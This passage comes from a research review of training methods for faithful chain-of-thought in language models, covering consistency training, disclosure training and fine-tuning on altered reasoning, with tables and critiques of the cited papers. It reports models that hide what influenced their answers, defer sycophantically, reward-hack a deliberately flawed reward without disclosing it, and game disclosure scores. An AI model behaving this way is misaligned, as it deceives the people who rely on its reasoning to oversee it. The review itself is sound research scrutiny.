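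The training also did not make the model more consistent when the same question was reworded. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each question and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all ten agree. Seven answers of A, two of B and one of C would give 1.16 bits. The average was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both the trained model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement. Learning to ignore a user's suggestion evidently did not teach the model to ignore irrelevant features in general.

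Accuracy on clean questions changed little. The clearest harm was on tasks where the model must repeat or accept something that looks like a mistake, such as copying a sentence without correcting its errors. Accuracy there fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The control's accuracy also fell, to 49.5%, so further training of any kind may explain some of the loss. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had started to ignore instructions that merely seemed misleading.

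### Is faithfulness a kind of consistency?

Chua and colleagues define faithfulness as simulatability, the property that *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measures. Under this definition, an explanation is unfaithful if it is inconsistent with the model's behaviour elsewhere, whether or not its steps are correct. This definition is practical because people can often see that two arguments conflict without knowing which one is right.

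The claim holds up well for a single cue. If the reasoning supports A and doesn't mention the user, a reader will expect the model to choose A whatever the user suggests. After consistency training, the reader is right more often.

But consistent reasoning can still be a rationalization. A model could take its answer straight from the question, with and without the cue, and both times write the same argument without using it to reach the answer. The study did not test whether editing the reasoning changed the answer, so it doesn't show that training made the model rely more on its reasoning. The reasoning written without the cue could also be justifying a prejudice that affects both prompts, in which case training would teach the model to reproduce that prejudice.

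The model can remove the inconsistency if it stops following the user's suggestion, or if it follows the suggestion and discloses this. Consistency training only teaches it to stop following the suggestion. To teach disclosure, the training examples have to contain it. For example, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting reasoning so that it mentions the cue.

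*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) applies the idea of consistency across different questions. The training data start with a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". A language model then writes a related question, such as "Can penguins fly?", and gives the answer that follows from the explanation, in this case "yes".

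This method trains the model to apply its stated reasons to new cases, which is closer to what a reader needs. The penguin example also shows the weakness of consistency as a goal, since a model can become more predictable by repeating a false generalization. The reported relative gains in consistency for LLaMA2-13B were modest, at 10.0% on the four training datasets and 4.5% on seven others.

Later work on a different kind of training gives further reason for caution. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped five other models predict what the trained models would do on changed inputs. The explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

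### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the method on newer models and compared it with a version that works inside the network. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Their alternative, activation consistency training, leaves the response alone. It adjusts the model so that its internal activity while reading the prompt with the cue resembles the original model's activity on the clean prompt:

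loss = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖² over layers and shared tokens

Here h(x′) is the activations at a given layer and token in the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the matching activations in the original model on the clean prompt. The average covers only the text after the cue, because training on every token made the model behave erratically.

The researchers first checked that the idea could work by copying Gemma 2 2B's activations on the clean prompt into the model as it read the prompt with the user's wrong suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations from a single layer raised this only to 65%.

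After training, the two methods gave similar results. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before training | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

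The methods seem to change the model in different ways. Training Gemma 3 4B to give matching responses moved its internal activity on the two prompts further apart. It also matters that the training responses come from the model itself. When the researchers trained Gemini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses instead, its resistance fell to 81.4%.

These results show that the method can reduce sycophancy in stronger models, but they reveal little about rationalization because Irpan and colleagues measured only the answers and turned off Gemini's thinking mode. They also used only wrong suggestions in training and testing, so a model that had learned to reject every suggestion would have scored well.

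### A reasoning model that mentions the cue less often

The evidence from reasoning models is less favourable. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, which they prompted to reason step by step. They trained both models to ignore an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on very hard exam questions, using six kinds of cue.

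Consistency training greatly reduced the influence of the trained cue in both models. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the average influence of the other five cues did not change significantly, mainly because the model became significantly more likely to follow a planted wrong answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo had improved slightly on that test. The difference might come from the model, the training cue or the harder questions. It is hard to claim that the method reliably reduces post-hoc rationalization when the two models changed in opposite directions on the test that measures it most closely.

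When a cue still changed the answer, both models' reasoning mentioned it much less often after consistency training. A control trained on clean prompts mentioned the cue about as often as before, so the consistency objective caused the drop. The saved response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and the model learns not to mention it either. If the cue still influences the answer, the reasoning is less faithful than before. The 2024 experiment could hardly have revealed this problem, because GPT-3.5-Turbo mentioned a user's suggestion only 4% of the time before training and 0% after.

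As an alternative, Imran and colleagues propose rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning and leaves the wording of the reasoning free. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let p be the share of answers with the cue that match the suggested option, and let p₀ be the share without it. A response to the prompt with the cue then earns:

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

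T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that gives the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Mentioning the cue has no direct effect on the reward.

Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than standard consistency training did. For the untrained cues, it reduced influence about as much in Llama and more in GPT-OSS-20B. It largely preserved disclosure, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often. The disclosure figures are probably high because the researchers counted any text that would not make sense without the cue, including indirect references. They applied the same standard to both methods, though, so the comparison is still informative.

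### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested what happens when the user is right. They compared response matching, activation matching, rate matching and attention pattern matching on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Attention pattern matching comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026).

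On questions the models got wrong without help, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is a disadvantage for users who know something the model doesn't. It is still consistent with faithfulness, because reasoning that doesn't mention a suggestion implies that the suggestion made no difference, whether it was right or wrong. Changing the training targets to account for correct suggestions did not solve the problem and mostly weakened the training.

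The training prompts had the cue at the start. When the researchers moved it to the end, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its effect. Training response matching on cues in several positions made it work on cues at the end too, but in Llama this made it half as effective against cues at the start.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. Before training, these heads carried the cue's influence to the answer. In the trained models, replacing these heads' activity with activity from a prompt without the cue corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Training had apparently weakened the cue's influence, but the cue still affected the answer through the same heads. The models in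 this study answered with only a letter, so the result may not apply to models that reason first.

According to Gupta and colleagues, two other studies from 2026 point to similar limits. Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with an equivalent target, and the models then agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer. Africa and Mani found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. This is a risk whenever a model learns from its own responses, because the training relies on those responses being good.

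## Training the reasoning to state what influenced the answer

Consistency training is meant to remove a cue's influence on the answer. Another approach leaves the influence in place and trains the model to state it in its reasoning. A model that follows a professor's wrong suggestion still gives the wrong answer, but its reasoning now includes the suggestion as the reason for that answer.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

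Peter Hase and Christopher Potts developed a broad version of this idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their method favours reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a counterfactual input. It has five steps:

1. **Pair the inputs.** In the cue version, the original input contains a cue and the counterfactual input is the same question without it. The six training cues include a professor's opinion, a fake answer key and a code comment that marks an option as correct. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. The researchers look for questions that the simulator would answer differently from the model, so that it has to use the model's reasoning.
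2. **Sample answers.** The model reasons and answers both inputs. It answers the original once in the cue version and 16 times in the general version.
3. **Predict the counterfactual answer.** The simulator reads the original question, reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the counterfactual input. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. **Rewrite misleading reasoning.** If no sample was faithful, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. If a cue changed the answer, the instructions are to argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, then state that the cue has changed it.
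5. **Train on good and bad examples.** Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds.

Let x, r and y be the original question, reasoning and answer, let x′ and y′ be the counterfactual question and the model's answer to it, and let g be the simulator. The simulator score is:

F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

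The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, g(x, y, x′). If only the first prediction is right, the reasoning helped. If only the second is right, the reasoning misled the simulator. Apart from a small constant, the training minimizes:

loss = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

The plus signs mark a faithful example and the minus signs a misleading one. The weight R is larger when the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. R can't be too large, because the model followed a cue in most of those cases, and training on them too heavily makes the model follow cues more often.

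One test question asks what would happen to the Sun's pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. The pull would double, but a comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same series as GPT-OSS-20B, stated that the marked option was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, noted that the comment seemed wrong, and chose the marked option anyway. The answer is still wrong, but a reader can now tell what the model would have said without the comment.

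### How well the simulator detects a cue's influence

In the cue version, the simulator works as a monitor for influence. Hase and Potts combine its recall (another word for sensitivity) with its specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) in the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

This is the square root of the monitorability score that Xiong and colleagues used.

On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. At a 3% false-positive rate, the G-mean would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92, a gain of 58 points. The paper reports gains of only 31 to 48 points across SNLI and three other datasets, so the recall figures presumably come from a different run or average.

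The main gain is about 35 points in G-mean, though the abstract calls it accuracy. The simulator's predictions without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The table gives G-means out of 100.

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, cues that support an option | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues not used in training | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-4B, cues not used in training | 35 | 61 |
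| gpt-oss-20b, same dataset as in training (MMLU) | 51 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-20b, science questions from a new dataset | 55 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medical exam questions from a new dataset | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues that argue against an option | 53 | 57 |

gpt-oss was instructed to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning through the question, which may have made its original reasoning less informative. This can't explain the whole effect, because Qwen3-235B was instructed to reason and improved by a similar amount. Without training, a prompt that described the test in detail raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

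The failure on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, is surprising. Every question had only two options, so a cue against A is logically a cue for B. Hase and Potts also trained and tested the model on the same four cues of this kind, so it did not have to generalize to new ones. The model learned the training examples perfectly but barely improved on new questions, so it had not learned to recognize when one of these cues had changed its answer. Hase and Potts suspect that it has trouble with negation.

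Training the model to be more open about cues cost little accuracy, usually 1 to 2 points.

### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

Hase and Potts also tried the method without rewriting, using pure reinforcement learning. This version sampled eight responses to each question and relied on some of them being faithful by chance. It took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, which the version with rewriting reached in two. On unfamiliar cues, it levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. It also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while the average with rewriting was 133.

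Reinforcement learning did worse even though the comparison used the simulator setup that suited it best, probably because a model that almost never admits following a cue produces few admissions to strengthen. Rewriting supplies these admissions directly, but they are written to instructions, so learning to produce them may not show that the model has learned to report on itself.

### Smaller gains on general questions

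On the general counterfactuals, simulator accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and part of that gain did not come from the reasoning. Before training, reading the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points on both SNLI and a set of questions about justice. After training, it improved accuracy by 2.4 points on SNLI and 3 points on the justice questions. On legal questions and everyday moral judgements, the simulator improved about as much without the reasoning, because training had made the model's answers more predictable but its explanations no more useful. On MMLU, simulator accuracy fell slightly.

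One reason may be that the model can't know what it should explain. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model guessed which cue to discuss, and a comment about an answer key didn't help when the next prompt contained a professor's opinion. General counterfactuals can change almost anything about a question, which presumably causes the same problem.

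### Verbalization fine-tuning before a flawed reward

Disclosure is especially useful when training encourages a model to exploit cues. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to disclose cues, a method they call verbalization fine-tuning.

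They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions with two of the cues from Chua and colleagues' tests, the black square and the planted wrong answer. When a cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention it, they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning the model had written without the cue, so that it reached the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. When the cue didn't change the answer, they trained the model on its reasoning from the prompt without the cue, as in consistency training.

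The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the examples, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned reward for choosing it. Their main measure is the share of all responses that follow a cue without disclosing it:

undetected cue use = cue influence rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

The table shows averages for the five kinds of cue that did not appear in the fine-tuning.

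| Preparation | Disclosure before RL | Disclosure after RL | Undetected cue use before RL | Undetected cue use after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning (RL), all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so they differed only in how often they disclosed it. The reward directly conflicted with consistency training, which had taught the model to ignore cues, but not with verbalization fine-tuning, because a model could admit following a cue and still earn the reward. Before RL, consistency training had the lowest rate of undetected cue use, so the better method depends on whether later training rewards cue use.

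Reinforcement learning included these five kinds of cue but did not reward the model for disclosing them. In a stricter test, Turpin and colleagues kept three of them out of both stages. The prepared model disclosed these cues 74% of the time when it followed them, and undetected cue use was 15%, compared with 63% without preparation. This is better evidence that disclosure generalized, although the researchers acknowledge that the new cues were fairly similar to the training cues.

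Verbalization fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 63%, compared with 65% for the model without this fine-tuning.

The quality of the disclosures also declined. Before reinforcement learning, most named both the cued answer and the answer the model would otherwise have favoured. Afterwards, many were closer to a stock remark that the model had a hint about the correct option. The researchers counted these ambiguous remarks as disclosures.

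They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the disclosure rate and specificity, where chance is 50%. It started at 68%, peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning, and fell to 57% as the model began to disclose on almost every prompt with a cue. Disclosing that often is sensible when the model follows nearly every cue, but readers can then learn little from the disclosures about which answers a cue changed.

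Hase and Potts compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b and found that their own raised G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. This probably overstates the difference, because they selected their training examples by whether a simulator could use them and then scored both methods with a simulator. Turpin and colleagues had instead asked for subtle edits that a judge would read. The comparison also left out the flawed reinforcement learning that verbalization fine-tuning was meant to prepare a model for.

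### Showing the reward model what the reasoning omits

Some training rewards can unintentionally teach a model to conceal what influenced its answer. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores responses roughly as people would. Its only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it can't detect whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) showed in *Truthful or Fabricated?* how this can lead to fabricated explanations being rewarded.

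In their "Math Book" test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems with the solution in the prompt and told it not to use the solution. When they sampled 16 responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses acknowledging the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. In the other test, "BiasQA", the model had to fill in a pronoun for someone identified by profession and was told not to rely on gender stereotypes.

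As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues use a method they call causal attribution, in which they run the model again with the forbidden information removed. Before the reward model scores the original response, they may add a sentence to it admitting that the model used the information. One version adds this sentence whenever the answer changes. A stricter version adds it only when the original answer was correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA) and the new answer was not.

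An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information and the reasoning did not acknowledge it. With the larger of two reward models, ordinary preference training raised the rate of unfaithful explanations on BiasQA from 13.7% to 20.8%. Training with the added admissions lowered it to 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the version. On Math Book, ordinary training raised the rate from 24.8% to 27.2%. The stricter version lowered it to 23.6%, but the simpler one raised it to 28.3%.

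The results support the diagnosis more strongly than the remedy. The method adds the admission even to responses that already disclosed the information, so the reward model penalizes responses whether or not they disclosed it. This discourages the model from using the information but doesn't clearly reward it for admitting that use. Acknowledgement usually increased, but unfaithful explanations may have become less common partly because the model relied less on what it was told to ignore.

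### Rewarding explanations written after the answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) directly reward models for disclosing what influenced their answers. The models answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. The training is meant to make this post-hoc explanation accurate.

The researchers insert either a random word or a person's opinion into a question. The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The insertion changes the answer in half the examples, so always or never mentioning it earns only 0.5 on average.

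The test score, phi-CCT, is the correlation across a dataset between whether an insertion changed the answer (I) and whether the model mentions the insertion (M). *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduced it as a score that a model can't raise without information about which words matter. Suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 did not. If the model mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the score is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / 10,000 = 0.60.

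| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions, new datasets | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Opinions | Random words | 0.05 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Random words | Random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Random words | Random words, new datasets | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
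| Random words | Opinions | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.06 → 0.07 |

The models learned the task they trained on, but random-word training barely carried over to new datasets. Training on one kind of insertion clearly transferred to the other only in Llama, from opinions to random words. The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to opinions, and suggests that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. The results table does not support that interpretation.

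Two features of the experiment make even the good scores less convincing. Cheah and colleagues determined each insertion's influence from the original model's answers and did not update these labels as the model changed. They also counted any mention of an inserted word as disclosure, even if the explanation gave the word no role. In one example, inserting the random word "tutorially" changed the answer to a question about giving directions. The trained Llama model earned the reward by repeating the word in its explanation, without suggesting that it had affected the answer.

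The researchers separately trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this on familiar kinds of examples, but this did not lead them to mention the influence in their explanations.

### A learned confession or a self-report?

A sceptic could say that these models learn stock wording and attach it to prompts that look like the training cues. The rewriting instructions in Counterfactual Simulation Training almost completely specify that wording, and the trained models follow it closely. When there are only two options, the simulator can infer the other answer from an admission that the cue changed the answer, so the cue test requires little more than correctly stating whether it did.

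But Hase and Potts found few false positives on SNLI, where a model that reported being influenced by every cue it saw would produce many. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained with verbalization fine-tuning also avoided false disclosures 97% of the time on unfamiliar cues. Both models could at least partly distinguish cues that changed their answers from cues that didn't. They might do this from outward signs, such as the difficulty of the question or the authority of the source, as an outside observer could.

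Writing the disclosure might also cause the behaviour it describes. A trained model that writes "I would answer A, but I will defer to the professor" may then answer B because of that sentence. The reasoning would then be faithful even if the model had no insight into its earlier behaviour. Neither team edited such sentences to see whether the answer changed, so this remains a guess.

The results on unfamiliar cues are the best evidence against simple memorization. Hase and Potts tested a plea from a user afraid of being fired, a claim about the model's own previous answer, and advice from a ouija board, none of which appeared in training. But each cue included an explicit suggested answer. A model could therefore handle them by looking for a suggested answer and stating whether it followed the suggestion. That habit is useful, but much narrower than reporting whatever influenced the model's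 answer.

The other results fit this narrower interpretation. Training on cues did not improve performance on general counterfactuals, or vice versa, and cues against an option remained difficult even after direct training. Cheah and colleagues likewise found little transfer between opinions and random words. Developers can reasonably use these methods to expose kinds of influence they already know to look for, provided the model does not learn to game the disclosure score. There is much less reason to expect a model to disclose an influence developers did not anticipate, such as an applicant's name in a loan decision, which does not directly suggest an answer.

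## Fine-tuning on altered reasoning so that the answer follows it

A model can learn to disclose a cue and still take its answer straight from the question. Another group of methods trains the model to base its answer on the reasoning. Researchers keep the question the same, alter the reasoning, and train the model to change its answer to match. They hope this will make the model less likely to bypass its reasoning when it answers.

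### One changed sign

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, illustrate the idea with a GSM8K problem. Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. The question is how much money she has left, and the model reasons:

```
4 × 2 = 8 dollars spent
20 − 8 = 12 dollars left
```

The researchers changed the minus sign in the last line to a plus sign and asked for the answer again. A model with ordinary fine-tuning still answered 12, while a model trained with their method answered 28, the sum of 20 and 8. In other problems, the researchers changed plus to minus.

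This example doesn't clearly show that the first model ignored its calculation, though they take it as proof. They changed the sign but not the result, so the altered line read "20 + 8 = 12 dollars". The first model may have copied the 12 from that line, in which case it was using the text. Also, 28 makes no sense as an answer, since Jessie can't end up with more money by buying crayons.

### FRODO

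FRODO, published in 2024, is an early version of this approach. Paul and colleagues developed it after a mediation analysis that compared how much models' answers depended on the question (the direct effect) and on the reasoning (the indirect effect). In one part, they gave 12 models reasoning written by GPT-4. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama 2 7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5. For the chat version, which Meta had also trained on human feedback, the figures were 1.4 and 36.7.

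Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning. Their results only partly support this, because ChatGPT had the same kind of training and its indirect effect on GSM8K was 57.8, compared with a direct effect of 16.6. The indirect effect also shrank on longer problems, falling for ChatGPT from 65.6 on two-step problems to 21 on six-step ones.

FRODO uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer.

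The writer learns from reasoning by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. It first learns to imitate correct reasoning. It then trains on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning for the same question, using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text:

loss = −log σ(f(x, r⁺) − f(x, r⁻))

Here x is the question, r⁺ is the correct reasoning, and r⁻ is the incorrect reasoning, which is either irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The function f is a score derived from the writer's own probabilities, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

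FRODO trains its answering model on a weighted sum of three losses. The crayon problem illustrates each loss, although FRODO's tests used commonsense and science questions. Let y⁺ be the correct answer, 12, and y⁻ the answer that follows from the altered reasoning, 28.

- **−log P(y⁺ | x, r⁺)** teaches the model to answer 12 after the correct reasoning.
- **−log P(y⁻ | x, r⁻)** teaches it to answer 28 after the altered reasoning, although the question is the same.
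- **max(0, 1 − [h(x, r⁺, y⁺) − h(x, r⁻, y⁺)])** compares the model's raw score h for the answer 12 in the two cases. The loss is zero only if correct reasoning raises that score by at least 1.

As published, the last formula has a plus sign before the bracket. This would train the model to do the opposite of what the text describes, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with a pair of models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on GPT-3's reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets.

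| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | FRODO |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large (0.77 billion parameters) | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| T5-3B | 73.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.3% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 79.3% |

The gain in reliance was smaller. In T5-3B, the indirect effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, which asks about relationships such as the one between friction and speed. Part of this gain could reflect better accuracy, because a model that starts with more correct answers has more accuracy to lose when the reasoning changes, and T5-3B's accuracy on StrategyQA had risen by 17 points. But the training on altered reasoning did contribute, since the indirect effect on StrategyQA was only 34.6 without the loss that teaches the altered answer.

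Preference training improved the writer only slightly. The researchers read 100 samples of its reasoning and found that the share that was relevant had risen from 74% to 77% on QuaRel and from 54% to 59% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

The advantage of using two models is that the one that writes the reasoning can't be justifying an answer the other has already chosen. But the answering model still sees the question, so it can ignore the reasoning.

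### Penalizing an answer that stays the same

Akter and colleagues use a single model and build the alteration into its training. They call the method counterfactual sensitivity regularization, and each training step works like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning T and an answer to question X.
2. A small editing network makes between one and three changes to the reasoning, producing T′. In arithmetic it swaps operators. In questions that draw on several documents, it may replace the name that connects them.
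3. An automatic checker confirms that T was valid and T′ is not. If this fails, the model trains on the correct answer alone.
4. The researchers compare the model's answer probabilities after T and after T′, and training pushes them apart.

The loss is:

loss = −log p(y* | T, X) − λ · KL(p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X))

The first term rewards the correct answer y*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments.

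Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.95 after the correct reasoning and 0.90 after the altered reasoning. If we count only two outcomes, "12" and "not 12", the divergence is about 0.02 and barely lowers the loss. If the altered reasoning instead cuts the probability to 0.05, the divergence is 2.65 and the loss falls by about 1.3.

This formula pushes the model away from 12 but not toward 28, so a model that gave a random answer after any broken step would also do well. FRODO's training, by contrast, specifies the new answer.

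The main measure, counterfactual outcome sensitivity, has the same limitation because it counts any change of answer. It is the share of correctly answered questions whose answer changes when the logic is altered. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents), ProofWriter (formal logic) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions).

| Dataset | Sensitivity, ordinary fine-tuning | Sensitivity, new method | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, new method |
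|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| HotpotQA | 25.1% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| ProofWriter | 19.8% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| PubMedQA | 28.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% |

Sensitivity rose greatly, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Raising λ to 1 reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 76.8% and sensitivity to 78.9%.

A model could score well by changing its answer after any edit, so Akter and colleagues also tried edits that kept the meaning. On HotpotQA, the trained model kept its answer after 94.3% of paraphrases, compared with 78.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also responded to some kinds of edit not in its training. Changing comparison signs in GSM8K reasoning changed its answer 71.4% of the time, up from 12.3%. The effect was much weaker on new datasets. After training on GSM8K, sensitivity on AQuA's algebra problems was 51.7%, compared with 34.2%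 for the ordinary model.

Other details make the headline figures less impressive. In 15.2% of GSM8K cases, the edit changed an operator that the answer did not depend on, and the trained model changed its answer in 47.3% of those cases. A model that understood its reasoning should have kept its answer, so this figure is too high, although Akter and colleagues treat it as too low.

Training also rewarded the editing network for edits that changed the answer a lot. In mathematics problems, 72% of its edits were in the last 30% of the reasoning steps. The model may therefore have learned to depend mostly on the end of its reasoning.

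### What the guarantee assumes

Akter and colleagues state a theorem that their method "provably forces" models to rely on reasoning instead of shortcuts. It assumes that edits cover more than half of the reasoning operators, that the edits have no causal connection to the shortcut, and that λ exceeds an unspecified minimum. A companion theorem, which ranks their measure above older ones based on deleting text, also assumes that the edited words directly cause the answer. The researchers checked 200 pieces of reasoning per dataset by hand and found that this was true of 85.2% of the operators in GSM8K and 71.4% in PubMedQA.

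The proof has a more basic problem. According to the proof, the sensitivity term sends no training signal to the shortcut because an edit leaves the shortcut untouched. Even if that were right, the other half of the loss would still reward the shortcut whenever it led to the correct answer.

A model could do very well on both terms of the loss, and even reach a sensitivity of 100%, without ever using its reasoning to work anything out. It would only have to take its answer from the question when the reasoning looks sound and give a different answer when it looks broken. Akter and colleagues say elsewhere that they view the theory as guiding principles and not as formal guarantees in practice, which is a fairer description.

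### Rewarding steps whose removal changes the answer

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use "rigidity" to mean that a model's answer stays the same regardless of changes to the reasoning. They measure it by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and leaving the rest unedited. On GSM8K, this changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8% of the time for its general-purpose GPT-5.4.

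Their remedy uses the test as a reinforcement learning reward. During training, they drop a random step and reward the model if its answer changes, and penalize it otherwise. A second version adds a constraint meant to stop the model from becoming less dependent on its steps. The constraint sets a fixed minimum for the average KL divergence between the answer probabilities with all the steps and with one step missing. If an update would take the divergence below that minimum, the researchers adjust the update.

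They tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 200 GSM8K problems, and compared it with three other forms of training:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −0.343 |
| Sensitivity regularization, with steps removed | −0.343 |
| FARL, which also makes the model unlearn memorized answers | −0.331 |
| Step-removal reward | −0.141 |
| Step-removal reward with the constraint | −0.129 |

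These numbers are hard to interpret. Basu and Chakraborty describe the average reward as a measure of task performance, then use it as evidence of increased dependence on individual steps. If the figure includes the bonus for necessary steps, it favours the methods that train on that bonus. They acknowledge that the experiment is preliminary and that they still need to measure rigidity after training. The comparison with sensitivity regularization also doesn't test the original method, which edits operators rather than removing steps.

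The constraint had no effect because every model satisfies it. It required V to be at least −0.05, and V is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Basu and Chakraborty report that V stayed at 0.0000035 during training and present this as a sign that the safety bound held. But a value that small means that removing a step hardly changed the answer probabilities, so by their own measure the model still barely depended on its individual steps.

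### Following mistakes instead of noticing them

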